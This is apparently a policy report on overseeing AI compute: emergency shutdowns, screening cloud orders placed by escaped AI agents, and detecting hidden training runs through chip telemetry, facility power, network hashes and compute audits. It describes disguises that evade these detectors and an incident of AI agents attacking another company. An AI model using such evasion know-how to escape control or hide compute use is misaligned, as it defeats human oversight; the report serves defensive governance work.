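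The law should require a government order to name the workload and the danger, impose the mildest step that would work, and expire after a few days unless a court or independent panel renews it. In an emergency, the court or panel could review the order after the shutdown. The law could also protect an operator that acts in good faith from claims by the customer, because the operator might otherwise hesitate to interrupt a customer that pays it $1 billion a month. If the order was unjustified, the law could entitle the customer to compensation.

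Operators should practise the shutdown procedure, since an untested one may fail or stop the wrong machines. Testing it on an idle part of a cluster would show how long each step takes.

### Screening for agents that acquire compute

An agent that escaped its developer's control would need machines to run on. It might use spare capacity that its developer already rents, take over another customer's account or open a new one. Egan and Heim suggest that identity checks could prevent an AI system from opening accounts. As a related example of enforcement, Heim and colleagues describe a provider disabling an uncontrollable AI system that behaves like a computer worm. A provider could combine these ideas by screening orders for signs that no authorised person is behind them.

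The amounts involved could be small. After the OpenCode leak, some users reported unauthorised charges of up to $1,700 in a single night. At $2 per chip-hour, that would rent 850 H100-hours, enough to run one copy of a large model on 35 chips for about a day. A check that starts near the compute needed for a frontier training run would miss rentals of this size. To catch them, screening would have to include the small accounts that Egan and Heim wanted to exempt.

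False alarms are a serious problem if unauthorised orders are rare. Suppose a provider receives a million orders a month, ten of them from unauthorised AI agents. If screening catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags 1% of the rest, staff will have to review about 10,000 false alarms to find the nine real cases. Companies also use agents legitimately to rent machines, so the fact that software placed an order is only weak evidence that no person authorised it.

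The first response to an alarm should therefore be mild. The provider could hold the order and ask a named person at the customer to confirm it by a method the agent cannot use, such as a call to a number already on file. This would extend the checks cloud companies make against payment fraud and would also help against human thieves. It would not help against an agent that stays on its developer's own machines, as OpenAI's agents presumably did while they attacked Hugging Face.

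### Overlap with developers' duties

Critics of site duties can argue that developers already have to secure their models and report serious incidents, so a second set of duties adds paperwork and lets each company blame the other. After an attack like the one in July, the developer could say the operator should have blocked the traffic, and the operator could say the developer had asked for an open connection.

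The burden of duplicate duties is clearest for cloud companies, which are already regulated in Britain and many of which run their own data centres. Mondaq reports that Microsoft wants the bill to exclude data centres that exist only to support another regulated service, so that it does not owe the same duties twice. A full exclusion could leave gaps in physical security if the cloud rules are weaker there. It would be safer to keep both sets of duties and let companies meet both with one report and one inspection.

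When the developer and the data-centre owner are separate companies, their duties complement each other, as Heim and colleagues argue, and some overlap is useful. When the developer's isolation failed in July, a second barrier controlled by another company might have held.

The law can make responsibility clearer by assigning each failure to the party that could have prevented it. The developer would be responsible for the list of permitted connections, and the operator for any connection its equipment allowed outside that list. Both would send their incident reports to the same office under a shared case number, so the office would see contradictions without searching for them. For example, the developer might report that its agents never left the test environment while the operator's records show traffic to an outside company.

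## Detecting large training runs from outside the workload

Comparing an operator's records with a developer's report only works if the records can show that training took place. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to establish this without taking the developer's word for it, and much later research starts from that proposal. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) The plan has three parts:

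- The chip's built-in software, or firmware, occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights in its memory.
- The developer keeps a transcript of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. An inspector can then check that retraining from the transcript would produce the saved weights.
- Governments track chip sales, so that nobody can build up a hidden stock.

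Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. A small sample is enough to find a large run because the run occupies so many chips. If a run uses 20,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, a random sample of 20 has about a 99% chance (1 − 0.8^20) of including at least one chip used in the run.

The transcripts would let inspectors enforce rules on the size of a training run and on other features, such as how much reinforcement learning a developer used. But the plan depends on firmware that the operator cannot alter, and many of the chips already sold in 2023 lacked the necessary security features. Shavit presented the plan as an outline with unsolved technical problems.

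Other researchers ask only whether a large training run is taking place, and look for evidence that requires less from the chip. The signals they use cannot show whether the resulting model is dangerous. As Shavit points out, beneficial and harmful training runs need the same hardware and may differ only in their code and data.

### What happens in a training step

Training repeats one step thousands or millions of times. When many chips train a model together, each step has four phases:

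1. In the forward pass, the model processes a batch of data and makes predictions.
2. In the backward pass, the chips calculate how each weight contributed to the errors. This takes about twice as much computation as the forward pass.
3. The chips exchange their results.
4. In the optimizer update, the chips change the weights.

Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much computation as running a finished model on it, because training adds a backward pass to the forward pass that inference uses. Training also has a regular rhythm, because all the chips wait for each other before starting the next step. Inference is usually less regular, since requests arrive at random and the server keeps adding them to its current batch and removing finished ones.

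### Billing and allocation records

A cloud company's bills show which machines a customer reserved and for how long. A frontier training run needs one large block of closely connected chips for weeks, while a company serving a finished model can use many smaller groups and add or drop them as demand changes.

These records are most useful for ruling customers out. At 40% utilisation, 5,000 H100s would need about 19 months to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP, so a regulator concerned with runs of that size can ignore a customer that rented them for one month. A customer with 100,000 connected chips needs a closer look, because it could use them for training or inference.

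Using billing data doesn't require installing anything, and Heim and colleagues judge that customers would find the data very difficult or impossible to alter. But the inspector has to trust the operator, who writes the records and may also be the laboratory under inspection.

Providers' technical records can supplement billing records. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites classifiers that used similar technical data, such as power consumption and network traffic, to identify AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model. The users in that research had no reason to hide their work. As of April 2026, according to the paper, nobody had systematically tested such classifiers against customers who disguised what they were doing.

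### Chip telemetry

Rahman and Tajdari (2026) published such a test in June, in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used telemetry, the readings that a chip produces about its own operation. They collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, including power, temperature, memory use and clock speed, once a second. None of the nine contains the customer's code, data or model weights.

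The study covered 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, with up to eight chips in one machine. Of these runs, 867 were training and 352 were inference. The rest left the chips idle or used them for other work, such as scientific simulation, video rendering and cryptocurrency mining. The classifier correctly labelled 98.2% of samples, each about 30 seconds long. It recognised 98.9% of the training samples and wrongly flagged 3.06% of the others as training.

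The 867 training runs included 421 that Rahman and Tajdari had disguised. They played both sides over five rounds, first designing disguises to defeat the current classifier and then retraining it to recognise them. It caught every disguise that it had trained on. Against unfamiliar ones, the results depended on what the evader knew:

- If the evader did not know how the classifier worked, average accuracy was 95.2%.
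- If the evader had studied the classifier's inner workings, detection fell to between 43% and 87%.
- If the training ran on several chips at once, detection was at least 99.6%.

The result for several chips is the most relevant to frontier training, though eight chips are still very few compared with a frontier run. Rahman and Tajdari think that communication between chips gives the classifier more to recognise. They also expect energy use to remain a useful signal as developers get better at disguising training, because training requires the extra computation of the backward pass.

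The reliability of these readings depends on who might want to falsify them. A cloud company checking a customer can collect them through its own system, which the customer does not control. An inspector checking the cloud company has a harder problem, because the company's software could report false values. Rahman and Tajdari therefore call for protected counters, a signed connection to the inspector and proof that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. According to *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026), chips and monitoring firmware with these protections do not yet exist.

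*Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) explores measurements that do not rely on the chip's built-in counters. These measurements track how long test operations and memory accesses take, because the timing changes when other work is using the chip. The results indicate that the chip is busy, which is weaker evidence than an indication that it is training a model. The tests also have to run on the operator's hardware.

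### Network traffic

During training, most data moves between chips inside the building. Inference for customers also sends a steady flow of requests and answers through the site's outside connections. A provider can measure both flows without reading their contents, but an outside inspector needs a reason to believe the measurements.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes a device to record everything that enters or leaves a data centre. The device would calculate a hash of the traffic, a short code that changes if the data changes and cannot be converted back into the data. The inspector would receive only the hashes, while the operator would keep the original data. Passive optical splitters, which divide a beam of light between two fibres, would let the operator check that nothing else reached the inspector.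 Neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other.

The inspector could later pick some hashes and require the operator to produce the matching data. A separate secure facility would rerun the computation and check the results without showing the inspector the data. If an operator has misreported a share p of its records, the chance that k random checks find at least one false record is:

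1 − (1 − p)^k

If 0.1% of records are false, checking 3,200 records at random gives about a 96% chance of finding at least one false record. The number of checks needed does not depend on how much traffic the site handles, so the method could suit a very large data centre. However, AI computations are still difficult to rerun exactly, because the same model and input can produce slightly different results.

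The device is meant to make it very hard to get the results of an undeclared run out through the monitored cables, but it would not detect training. Someone would also have to guard the building against other connections. A hidden run could still finish, and its model could stay inside. Cankaya and colleagues leave monitoring of the internal links, which carry data between chips during a computation, for later work.

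They have published a design but not built the device. They estimate that a demonstration version would cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months, with comparatively little spent on parts.

### Facility power

An inspector can attach a tamper-protected power meter to a site's supply cable. The operator controls everything behind the meter but cannot change its readings. In April 2026, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reported finding no published false-alarm rates for detecting training from power use. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) provided some in October, based on simulated data centres.

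The method checks power use for the regular cycle that training produces. About once a second, power use rises while the chips calculate and falls while they exchange results. In the simulation, inference caused larger power swings, but they followed no regular cycle.

The cycle is hard to follow because its length changes. One slow or overheated chip delays all the others, and the delay may last for hours. Kimpson and colleagues borrowed a tracking method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves. It divides a five-minute recording into overlapping frames of 16 seconds and measures how strongly each frequency stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the highest score:

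score = average strength along the path − penalty for jumps in frequency

A training run that gradually slows from 1.0 to 0.8 cycles a second keeps a high score because the path can follow the change. Random peaks in inference power get a low score because a path joining them needs many jumps.

Each simulated site had one main job, which took 90% of the peak computing power, and several smaller training and fine-tuning jobs. The method had to determine whether the main job was training or inference. When the operator did not try to hide the training, the method detected between 96% and 100% of training runs, depending on how much the rhythm drifted, at a false-alarm rate of 1%. A test that looked for a fixed frequency detected 98% of runs when the rhythm was perfectly steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately.

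The inspector needs a meter that takes at least two readings a second and averages each over no more than half a second. With one reading a second, detection fell to 33%. An electricity meter that records consumption every 15 minutes would therefore be useless for detecting large training runs, although it can show that a site is large. Whether two readings a second is enough depends on the meter's design, since a meter that filters out fast changes would need about 3.4.

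Kimpson and colleagues tested eight ways to disguise training at 46 settings. Detection stayed at 95% or higher in 43 of them. The strongest disguise hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but a real run lasts for weeks, so the inspector can combine many observations. This caught 44% of these runs within an hour, 75% within six hours and 87% within a day, with the false-alarm rate set to 0.1% per run.

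In an experiment with a small language model of 30 million parameters, this disguise increased the compute needed to reach the same result by 93%. Careful tuning reduced that increase to 81%. A second disguise required 267% more compute, and the inspector still detected every such run within six hours. In the earlier example, a run of 10^26 FLOP cost $139 million at $2 per chip-hour, so a 93% increase would add about $129 million. However, nobody knows whether the increase would be the same for frontier models.

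Watching for longer than a day would catch few additional runs. Of the 200 simulated runs that used the strongest disguise, 26 went undetected for the whole day, and the method would probably never have flagged 25 of those. A developer that could afford the extra compute for this disguise would therefore have a modest chance of evading this test, even under longer monitoring.

**How much computing took place.** The rhythm of power use can reveal training but does not measure its size. An inspector might hope to work out the size from the total energy, but the energy needed per operation varies with the data, the number format and the chip's voltage. In *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, Kimpson and colleagues calculate the most hidden work that a given energy total could conceal. If the machines have time for it, the limit is:

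hidden operations = (range of energy per declared operation × declared operations + uncertainty in other power use) ÷ lowest energy per hidden operation

Suppose a site declares 100 operations, each of which could use between 1.0 and 1.5 joules. The energy used for cooling and idle chips is uncertain by 10 joules, and a hidden operation needs at least 1 joule. The site could then hide up to (0.5 × 100 + 10) ÷ 1 = 60 operations.

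An analysis using measurements from Nvidia A100 chips found that hidden work could in the worst case equal 1.16 times the machine's full capacity in the declared number format. The figure can exceed 1 because chips work faster in some formats than in others. A schedule built to test this limit hid work equal to at least 0.41 of that capacity. When the inspector had the most additional information and control, including the ability to rerun the declared work, the limit fell to 0.059.

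These fractions are large next to the legal thresholds. At peak speed, 100,000 H100s could perform about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days. If the A100 results applied to them:

- 0.41 of capacity would be about 1.1 × 10^26 operations, just above the American threshold
- 0.059 would be about 1.5 × 10^25, above the European threshold but well below the American one

Total energy is therefore a poor way to enforce a compute threshold unless the inspector can also check the declared work.

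### Current drawn by individual chips

A probe on a chip's power cable gives a much more detailed signal than a meter for the whole building. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a current probe around the supply cables of one Nvidia H200 and took ten million readings a second. Their 930 ordinary five-second recordings covered 17 open-weight models and 25 types of non-AI work.

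A classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including on models that were not in its training data. The clearest sign of training was the optimizer update, a phase that inference lacks. Gargiulo and Kulp expect memory speed to limit this phase, which would explain why the chip draws less power during it.

Gargiulo and Kulp also made 680 recordings of training disguised with four strategies, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on the other three. It detected at least 99% of recordings for three of the disguises. For the fourth, it detected 48% to 88%, but adding a rule for detecting the optimizer update raised this to at least 98%. These results compare well with the telemetry results, although the two studies used different disguises and Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip.

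Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tried another approach in November, also on one H200. The operator declares what the chip will do, and the inspector records the current during that work. Afterwards, the system raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from that recording, so the inspector does not have to predict how an operator might disguise training.

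The system detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among declared inference, usually within about three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. But the chip was idle for almost all of that time, and the test included less than half an hour of inference. No false alarm occurred during inference, but that period was too short to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as about six an hour.

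The recordings of declared work have to be complete. An isolation forest, a method for finding unusual data, learns from one set of them, and a second set determines how unusual a reading must be to cause an alarm. Kimpson found that mistakes in these sets had very different effects:

- With idle time missing from both sets, the system was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. An inspector would notice this immediately.
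- With idle time in the second set but missing from the first, the system treated very unusual readings as normal. It missed all 188 episodes and raised no false alarms.

Undeclared training in either set can also make the system miss later training without warning, so the inspector must control the recording sessions. Kimpson recommends recording on several days, because recordings from a single session led to false alarms on 29% of the same kind of inference on other days. Inspectors should also periodically run known training, including types that closely resemble declared work, to confirm that the alarm works.

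An alarm in this system means only that the chip ran something undeclared. Undeclared test programs unrelated to AI set it off almost continuously. This would be acceptable if the operator had promised to run only declared workloads, as it might under a treaty, but a commercial cloud company with thousands of customers could hardly declare every workload in advance.

### False alarms across many workloads

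Suppose inspectors use facility power to monitor 10,000 honest workloads and five hidden training runs for a day, with a separate meter reading for each. All five hidden runs use the strongest disguise that Kimpson and colleagues tested. At their day-long rates, the inspectors should expect:

- 10,000 × 0.1% = 10 false alarms
- 5 × 87% = 4.35 hidden runs caught

About 14 workloads would set off an alarm, and only three in ten of those would be hidden training. The inspectors would have about an even chance of catching all five runs. Ten false alarms are manageable if inspectors first ask the operator for its records, but far too many if each alarm leads to a shutdown.

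The real number of false alarms could be higher. Three of the 2,000 honest runs in the simulation caused an alarm, a rate of 0.15%, which would mean 15 false alarms. With so few cases, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 0.44%, or 44 false alarms.

Combining a day's observations into one test greatly reduces false alarms. If inspectors instead acted on every five-minute observation at a 1% false-alarm rate, 10,000 workloads would produce 28,800 false alarms a day. The day-long test should also keep its false-alarm rate if it continues for a month, as long as errors in successive observations are independent. Inspectors who kept the test running would still expect about ten false alarms over the month, while those who restarted it every morning would expect about 300.

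Billing records can further reduce the number of false alarms. If only 200 of the honest workloads have enough chips for a run above the legal threshold, and inspectors follow up only alarms from workloads of that size, the expected number falls to 0.2. Inspectors could still miss training divided among several providers unless they combined the providers' records.

All these figures depend on honest workloads resembling the simulated inference. Kimpson and colleagues also tested five loads they classed as non-training but whose rhythm resembled training, including regularly timed inference requests and an ordinary computing loop. Their classifiers labelled at least 97% of the recordings of each load as training. A site that processes large batches of documents every night might trigger an alarm each time, so inspectors would have to learn what is normal there before relying on the meter.

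Monitoring chips individually multiplies the false alarms. If each of 100,000 chips caused one every 8.8 hours, as in Kimpson's experiment, the site would produce more than 11,000 an hour. Inspectors could ignore alarms unless many chips raised them together. This would suit large training runs, but Kimpson did not test it.

### From one chip to a full data centre

| Signal | Who provides the instrument | Must the inspector trust the operator? | What researchers have tested |
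|---|---|---|---|
| Billing and allocation | Operator already keeps the records | Yes | Routine commercial use, but not as a check on a dishonest operator |
| Chip telemetry | Chipmaker builds in the counters; operator collects the readings | Yes, until chips have protected counters | Real hardware, up to eight chips in one machine |
| Network traffic | Operator and inspector install a shared device | Not for the hashes, but the site needs physical monitoring | A design only |
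| Facility power | Inspector | Not for the readings | Simulated sites; some costs of concealment measured on one A100 |
| Chip current | Inspector, with access to the machines | Not for the readings; declared work must be recorded under supervision | One H200 |

None of these experiments took place in a full data centre. Kimpson and colleagues plan to test their power method on real training across many chips but do not yet have the equipment. They based their model of training power on published measurements, but they built their model of inference power themselves and have not compared it with real recordings.

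The power signal may be clearer at full scale. On a single A100, the training rhythm changed power use by only about 0.4%, because the chip had no others to wait for. The simulation assumes that power use in a large cluster drops by about 30% each time the chips exchange results. Adding chips also makes the signal stronger relative to some interference. If 10,000 chips train together, their shared rhythm is 10,000 times as strong as one chip's, while unrelated fluctuations from their power controls grow only about 100-fold.

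Batteries could also weaken the signal. Some operators may install them to protect the electricity grid from rapid swings in demand, and they would smooth out the rhythm that training creates in the site's power draw. The inspector could then place a meter between the batteries and the chips, or on the batteries themselves, which would have to charge and discharge in the same rhythm.

Probes on 100,000 chips, each taking ten million readings a second at an assumed two bytes per reading, would generate two terabytes of data a second. Gargiulo and Kulp found that their classifier worked almost as well with 1/256 of the readings, which would reduce the total to about eight gigabytes a second. Monitoring a random sample of chips, as Shavit proposed for inspections, would cost far less than putting a probe on every one.

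Coverage of newer forms of training is a larger gap. Gargiulo and Kulp's ordinary training recordings cover three ways of fine-tuning a model but no reinforcement learning, and the facility-power method looks only for training in which all the chips work in the same rhythm. Much of the work in reinforcement learning is inference, so a developer could use a large amount of compute to improve a model while much of the hardware showed none of the signs these experiments used to recognise training.

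## Designing a monitoring regime

Power meters and chip readings can miss reinforcement learning, and a cloud company's bills do not show what its customers ran on its chips. Developers know what they ran, but they may have reasons not to report all of it. A monitoring regime would therefore collect records from several companies with different interests and give someone the authority to compare them.

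The records build on each other. A register of chips sets an upper limit on how much computing can have taken place, and customer checks link each block of chips to a verified company. Operators' totals show how much compute each company had, and the developer's own log records what it was used for. Measurements and inspections then test the claims for which one company is the only source.

### A register of sites and chips

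Each entry in the register would give a site's location and power capacity, the number and type of its AI chips, the owners of the building and of the chips, and the operator. The operator would file the entry and the owners would confirm the parts they know. They would also have to report changes, because chips moved between sites could otherwise appear twice or not at all.

With the threshold suggested earlier for capacity reports, 10^19 operations per second, the register would cover sites with about 10,000 H100s or more. A site with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in 30 days. If the operator reports 6 million hours of customer use, the other 1.2 million should appear as idle time or as the operator's own work.

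A register is weakest against undeclared sites. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* is a draft design for checking compliance with an AI agreement between rival states. A reader raised this problem, pointing out that such a system needs trusted tracking of chips. The author agreed but left the problem out of scope, considering it more political than technical.

Regulators can look for undeclared sites by checking chip sales, import records and applications for grid connections. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* adds remote infrared imaging, which can detect a data centre's heat. If suppliers sold 400,000 chips into a country and the register accounts for 340,000, the regulator has 60,000 to trace. Many of these may be in sites below the threshold, so the sales records need to name the buyers.

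American export rules already produce some of this information. Under the remote access rule, for example, suppliers report monthly on exempt shipments to five countries. According to Holland & Knight, the same rule removed the validated end-user authorisation for data centres, under which foreign sites were to report their chips, customers and compute use twice a year. That arrangement was more useful than the monthly supplier reports.

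### Checking where chips are

A register entry can be out of date the day after an owner files it. Location verification lets a chip prove roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, and the chip signs it with a secret key stored in its hardware and sends it back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so the delay limits how far away the chip can be:

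maximum distance = round-trip time in milliseconds × 200 km ÷ 2

If a server in Singapore receives a chip's reply after 8 milliseconds, the chip is within 800 kilometres. It could be in Kuala Lumpur but not in Shanghai, which is about 3,800 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply, but that only makes the chip seem farther away. To make it seem nearer, the smuggler would have to extract its key and use it in a machine close to the server. A chip that is switched off sends no reply, so the regulator has to ask about any long silence.

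The Chip Security Act, introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would make such checks compulsory for exports. As introduced, it would give the Commerce Department 180 days from enactment to require location verification on advanced chips before they leave the country. Exporters would also have to tell the department if they learned that a chip had gone to an unauthorised place or user, or that someone had tampered with it. The bill does not appear to have become law.

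In November 2026, Nvidia made location verification a requirement for some overseas cloud providers. A seller can impose such a condition faster than Congress can pass a law, but it can also drop the condition, and it cannot apply it to chips sold by Google or anyone else. A chipmaker also has a conflict of interest, since it may lose customers if it reports missing chips. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes Nvidia as caught up in an unresolved scandal over diverted chips that same month. Failed location checks should therefore be reported directly to the regulator as well as to the seller.

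Even a perfect location check does not show how a chip is used. A chip in Malaysia returns the same result whether it serves a local hospital or a laboratory in Shanghai.

### Operators' logs and who keeps them

For each customer, an operator would log the site, the type and number of chips, the start and end times, and the volume of data entering and leaving. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates billing and technical records of this kind as deployable now. Their main gap is that each provider sees only its own customers, and nobody collects such records from companies that run machines on their own premises.

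Monthly totals of compute use would fit the way cloud companies already bill. They would be too slow to serve as the only warning, because 100,000 H100s can complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in 29 days. An operator could also notify the regulator within a day or two of giving one customer a very large block of connected chips.

The regulator does not need to hold the detailed logs, because an operator could keep them and file only the totals and a hash of the full log. The hash prevents an operator from secretly rewriting its records after an investigation begins, but not from making false entries to begin with.

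Keeping the details with operators also avoids creating one very attractive target for hackers. But the operators then have to protect those details, and some do not. Cybernews' *Nvidia monitoring bug could have knocked AI offline* reports that the security company Lava found more than 2,000 GPU servers whose monitoring tool was open to anyone on the internet. An outsider could see which chips an organisation had and how heavily it was using them.

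### Dean and Larsen's compute disclosures

Operators' totals don't show what the compute was used for. The most detailed plan for reporting its use is Dean and Larsen's, published in November 2026.

**Logging.** The developer keeps a database of all the compute it uses, in chip-hours. Every entry records the type of chip and the time window. The other fields depend on the kind of work:

- Research and development: the owner of the job, its code and datasets, the jobs and agents it started, and the agent that started it.
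- Inference for customers: the account, the model, the amount of text, and whether the results feed into training.
- Inference inside the company: the same, plus any AI research jobs that it launched.
- Monitoring: the owner, the model, the amount of text, and the workloads that it watches.

The log also keeps transcripts of what models read and wrote, except where the company has promised not to retain data. The links between jobs matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. An auditor who finds a suspicious training job can use the links to trace it to the person or agent responsible.

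**Converting between chips.** An hour on a new chip can provide as much computation as several hours on an old one, so the developer converts everything into a common unit such as H100-equivalents. The conversion ratio can change the share of compute attributed to research. If a company uses 50,000 H100s to serve customers and 50,000 of Google's TPUv7 chips for research, counting each TPUv7 as 2.3 H100s puts research at 70% of the compute. An assumed ratio of 1.8, perhaps based on memory speed instead of peak calculation speed, puts it at 64%. Dean and Larsen would make companies publish their ratios so that outsiders could at least redo the calculation.

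AI classifiers and human reviewers then sort the workloads into "capabilities" work and everything else. Capabilities work includes training stronger models, running experiments to improve algorithms or data, generating training data, and any internal inference that supports these. Work that advances both capabilities and safety counts as capabilities. Reinforcement learning would count whenever it makes a model stronger, even if the chips' power use resembles ordinary inference. Idle chips, including spares and new racks not yet in use, have their own category.

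Dean and Larsen admit that they have no crisp definition of capabilities work and that many cases are borderline. Casper, Bailey and Schreier, in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn more generally that ambiguous counting rules create loopholes. They also say accounting standards should not discourage companies from reducing risks. A rule that counted safety testing as capabilities work could do that, because a company near its limit would have a reason to test less.

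**The example.** Dean and Larsen illustrate a company's disclosure before and after it deliberately slows its research:

| Use of compute | Ordinary allocation | After the slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Serving customers, where the results feed into training | 2% | 1% |
| Safeguard classifiers, which look for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Capabilities research and development | 64% | 19% |
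| Other research and development | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |
| **Total for capabilities (second and fourth rows)** | **66%** | **20%** |

These are invented figures for an imaginary company. The disclosures are meant to let a laboratory show its competitors that it has moved compute out of capabilities research. Dean and Larsen estimate that a 15% cap from January 2027 would delay an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly improve AI, by about a year. That forecast is rough and the event may not happen, but the disclosures would be useful even without the cap. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, proposes moving resources away from risky automated research only if that research crosses a threshold set in advance. To enforce that rule, regulators would also need to know how the compute was being used.

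The company would report perhaps every two weeks. Besides its compute allocation, it would publish its method, its estimated error rate, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and descriptions of about 30 projects from outside the capabilities category, chosen at random with larger projects more likely to be picked. If a tenth of the compute reported outside that category were really used for capabilities work, a sample of 30 would include some of that work about 96% of the time (1 − 0.9^30). If the share were only 2%, the chance would fall to 45%. To detect the misclassification, someone would also have to recognise the work from the company's own description.

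In an audit, a third party verifies the disclosure. Dean and Larsen's estimate of about 6% error assumes stronger measures than the basic audit, because cheating would become valuable during a real slowdown. How much the error matters depends on what the 6% refers to. If it means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reports 15% could be using 21%, which is 40% over the 15% cap. The same error would make little difference for a company that reports 66%.

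Dean and Larsen admit that executives might lie, or that staff might conspire without their knowledge. Without lying outright, a company could also use compute outside its own accounts or classify capabilities work as something else. Dean and Larsen want each report to state that the company has done neither. They would first place the disclosures in the safety framework that California's SB 53 requires, and later in financial statements or another channel where misreporting carries real liability. They expect a chief executive who has to sign such a statement to check it carefully. They also say that they published quickly and are not very confident in any particular detail.

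Compute held outside the company is the harder of these weaknesses to fix from within, because an auditor can read an entire log without learning about machines missing from it. A register and operators' totals can help reveal those machines.

### Adding up one developer's compute

An operator's total for a developer's compute use helps an auditor only if someone can connect it with the same developer's totals elsewhere. Seferis and Fist (2026), in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, examine how a developer might avoid that connection. It could train a model in stages, moving the partly trained weights from one provider to the next. It could train on several providers' machines at once and regularly combine the updates. Or it could disguise training as another workload, such as a weather simulation.

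The method has two steps. Each provider first compares a job's total compute, speed and internal network bandwidth with three thresholds. A job that exceeds all three counts as training, and one that exceeds only one or two counts as potential training. The threshold for total compute would be low, perhaps 10^24 operations where the legal threshold is 10^26, so that fragments of a large run still exceed it.

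The second step combines one customer's jobs across all providers. It adds up jobs that follow one another and simultaneous jobs that exchange a lot of data. If the combined compute or speed is high enough for a frontier model, the customer goes on a list for inspection. Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job does not help much, because fake activity can add to the job's compute but cannot reduce it.

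Training a model at several sites at once creates traffic between them that a monitor could detect. Low-communication methods have reduced that traffic about 500-fold, in experiments with models of up to a billion parameters on four servers. Training a model with a trillion parameters, at two bytes each, requires sending about 2 terabytes per update. With one update every 500 steps and one second per step, the link still carries an average of 4 gigabytes a second. Monitoring this traffic would fail if the parts of a model could train almost independently and be joined at the end. Researchers have tried this on a small scale, but nobody has shown that it works for a frontier model.

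The thresholds would produce many false alarms. Seferis and Fist want the speed threshold low enough that a customer who stays below it would need at least three years to train a frontier model. For a run of 10^26 operations, the threshold would equal about 1,060 H100s at peak speed. A company that served a finished chatbot on 2,000 H100s would exceed it and go on the list. Seferis and Fist accept such false alarms because they expect only a handful of providers and customers to matter, but the world's 15 million H100-equivalents would make about 14,000 blocks of that size. A regulator would need developers' explanations and the detection methods described earlier to shorten the list.

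The second step also needs to know that two accounts belong to the same customer. There are three main ways to find out.

A common identifier would give each developer the same code at every provider. Finance already has such a code, the 20-character Legal Entity Identifier. Such a code would let providers report without revealing the customer's name to each other, a privacy protection that Seferis and Fist suggest. But a developer with ten subsidiaries could have ten codes, so the identifier has to link each subsidiary to its ultimate parent. Someone also has to collect the totals for the identifier to be useful.

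Each provider would send its compute-use figures to a central registry, and no provider would see a competitor's. However, the registry could compel reports only from providers within its jurisdiction, and a leak would expose the whole industry's customer data.

The cheapest remedy is to require developers to declare every compute provider they use, although a dishonest developer would leave one out. The declaration can cover foreign clouds, which a domestic registry cannot reach, and compute that a company receives without paying cash, as Cursor did at Colossus 2.

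The developer's list and the registry work best together because each can reveal omissions in the other. If a provider reports a customer that did not list it, the regulator can ask the developer to explain, and if a developer lists a provider that filed nothing, the regulator can contact that provider. This comparison misses only providers absent from both records, and the chip register may still reveal those with large sites.

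None of these remedies covers a developer that pays to use a rival's model for its research. It could pay for a coding agent by the amount of text processed, without renting any chips. Lifland counts this among the gaps an auditor would have to close, and Heim and colleagues exclude services that sell access to finished models from their definition of compute providers. The seller would log the work as serving customers. Developers would have to declare such purchases separately, perhaps by the amount they spend.

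### An example with three suppliers

Suppose a developer uses three sites for 30 days. It rents 60,000 H100s from one cloud company and 20,000 TPUv7s from another. It also runs 40,000 H100s itself on a campus where an investment fund's SPV owns the building and the chips.

Both cloud companies register their sites and report the developer's total under its identifier. The SPV reports the number of chips it owns, names the developer as operator and identifies whoever can direct the SPV. The developer registers the campus as its operator, lists all three suppliers and files its own log totals with a breakdown by purpose. The auditor then converts the figures into millions of H100-hours:

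| Site | Other party's record | Developer's log | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| First cloud company | 43.2 billed | 42.8 | 0.4 |
| Second cloud company | 33.1 billed (14.4 × 2.3) | 33.1 | 0 |
| Campus | 28.8 available, from the SPV's chip count | 24.0 | 4.8 |
| Total | 105.1 | 99.9 | 5.2 |

At 40% utilisation, each supplier provided enough compute for between 4 × 10^25 and 6 × 10^25 FLOP, below the American threshold. Together they provided enough for about 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP. Only the combined figure shows that the developer could have completed a reportable run that month.

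The gap at the first cloud company is under 1% and probably has an ordinary cause, such as machines that failed after the company had billed for them. An auditor could accept it once, but if it recurred every month it would add up to 4.8 million hours in a year. The auditor should therefore keep a running total instead of accepting each small difference separately.

The campus needs more attention. The missing 4.8 million hours equal about 6,700 chips running all month. The developer might say that the chips were idle, but then its log should have listed them as idle. It might instead say that they had not yet been installed, which delivery records and a visit can confirm. Power use can also be checked, since the servers would draw about 51 megawatts with all 40,000 chips busy and about 42 with 33,300 busy, although idle chips draw some power too. A reading near 51 would be inconsistent with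 both explanations.

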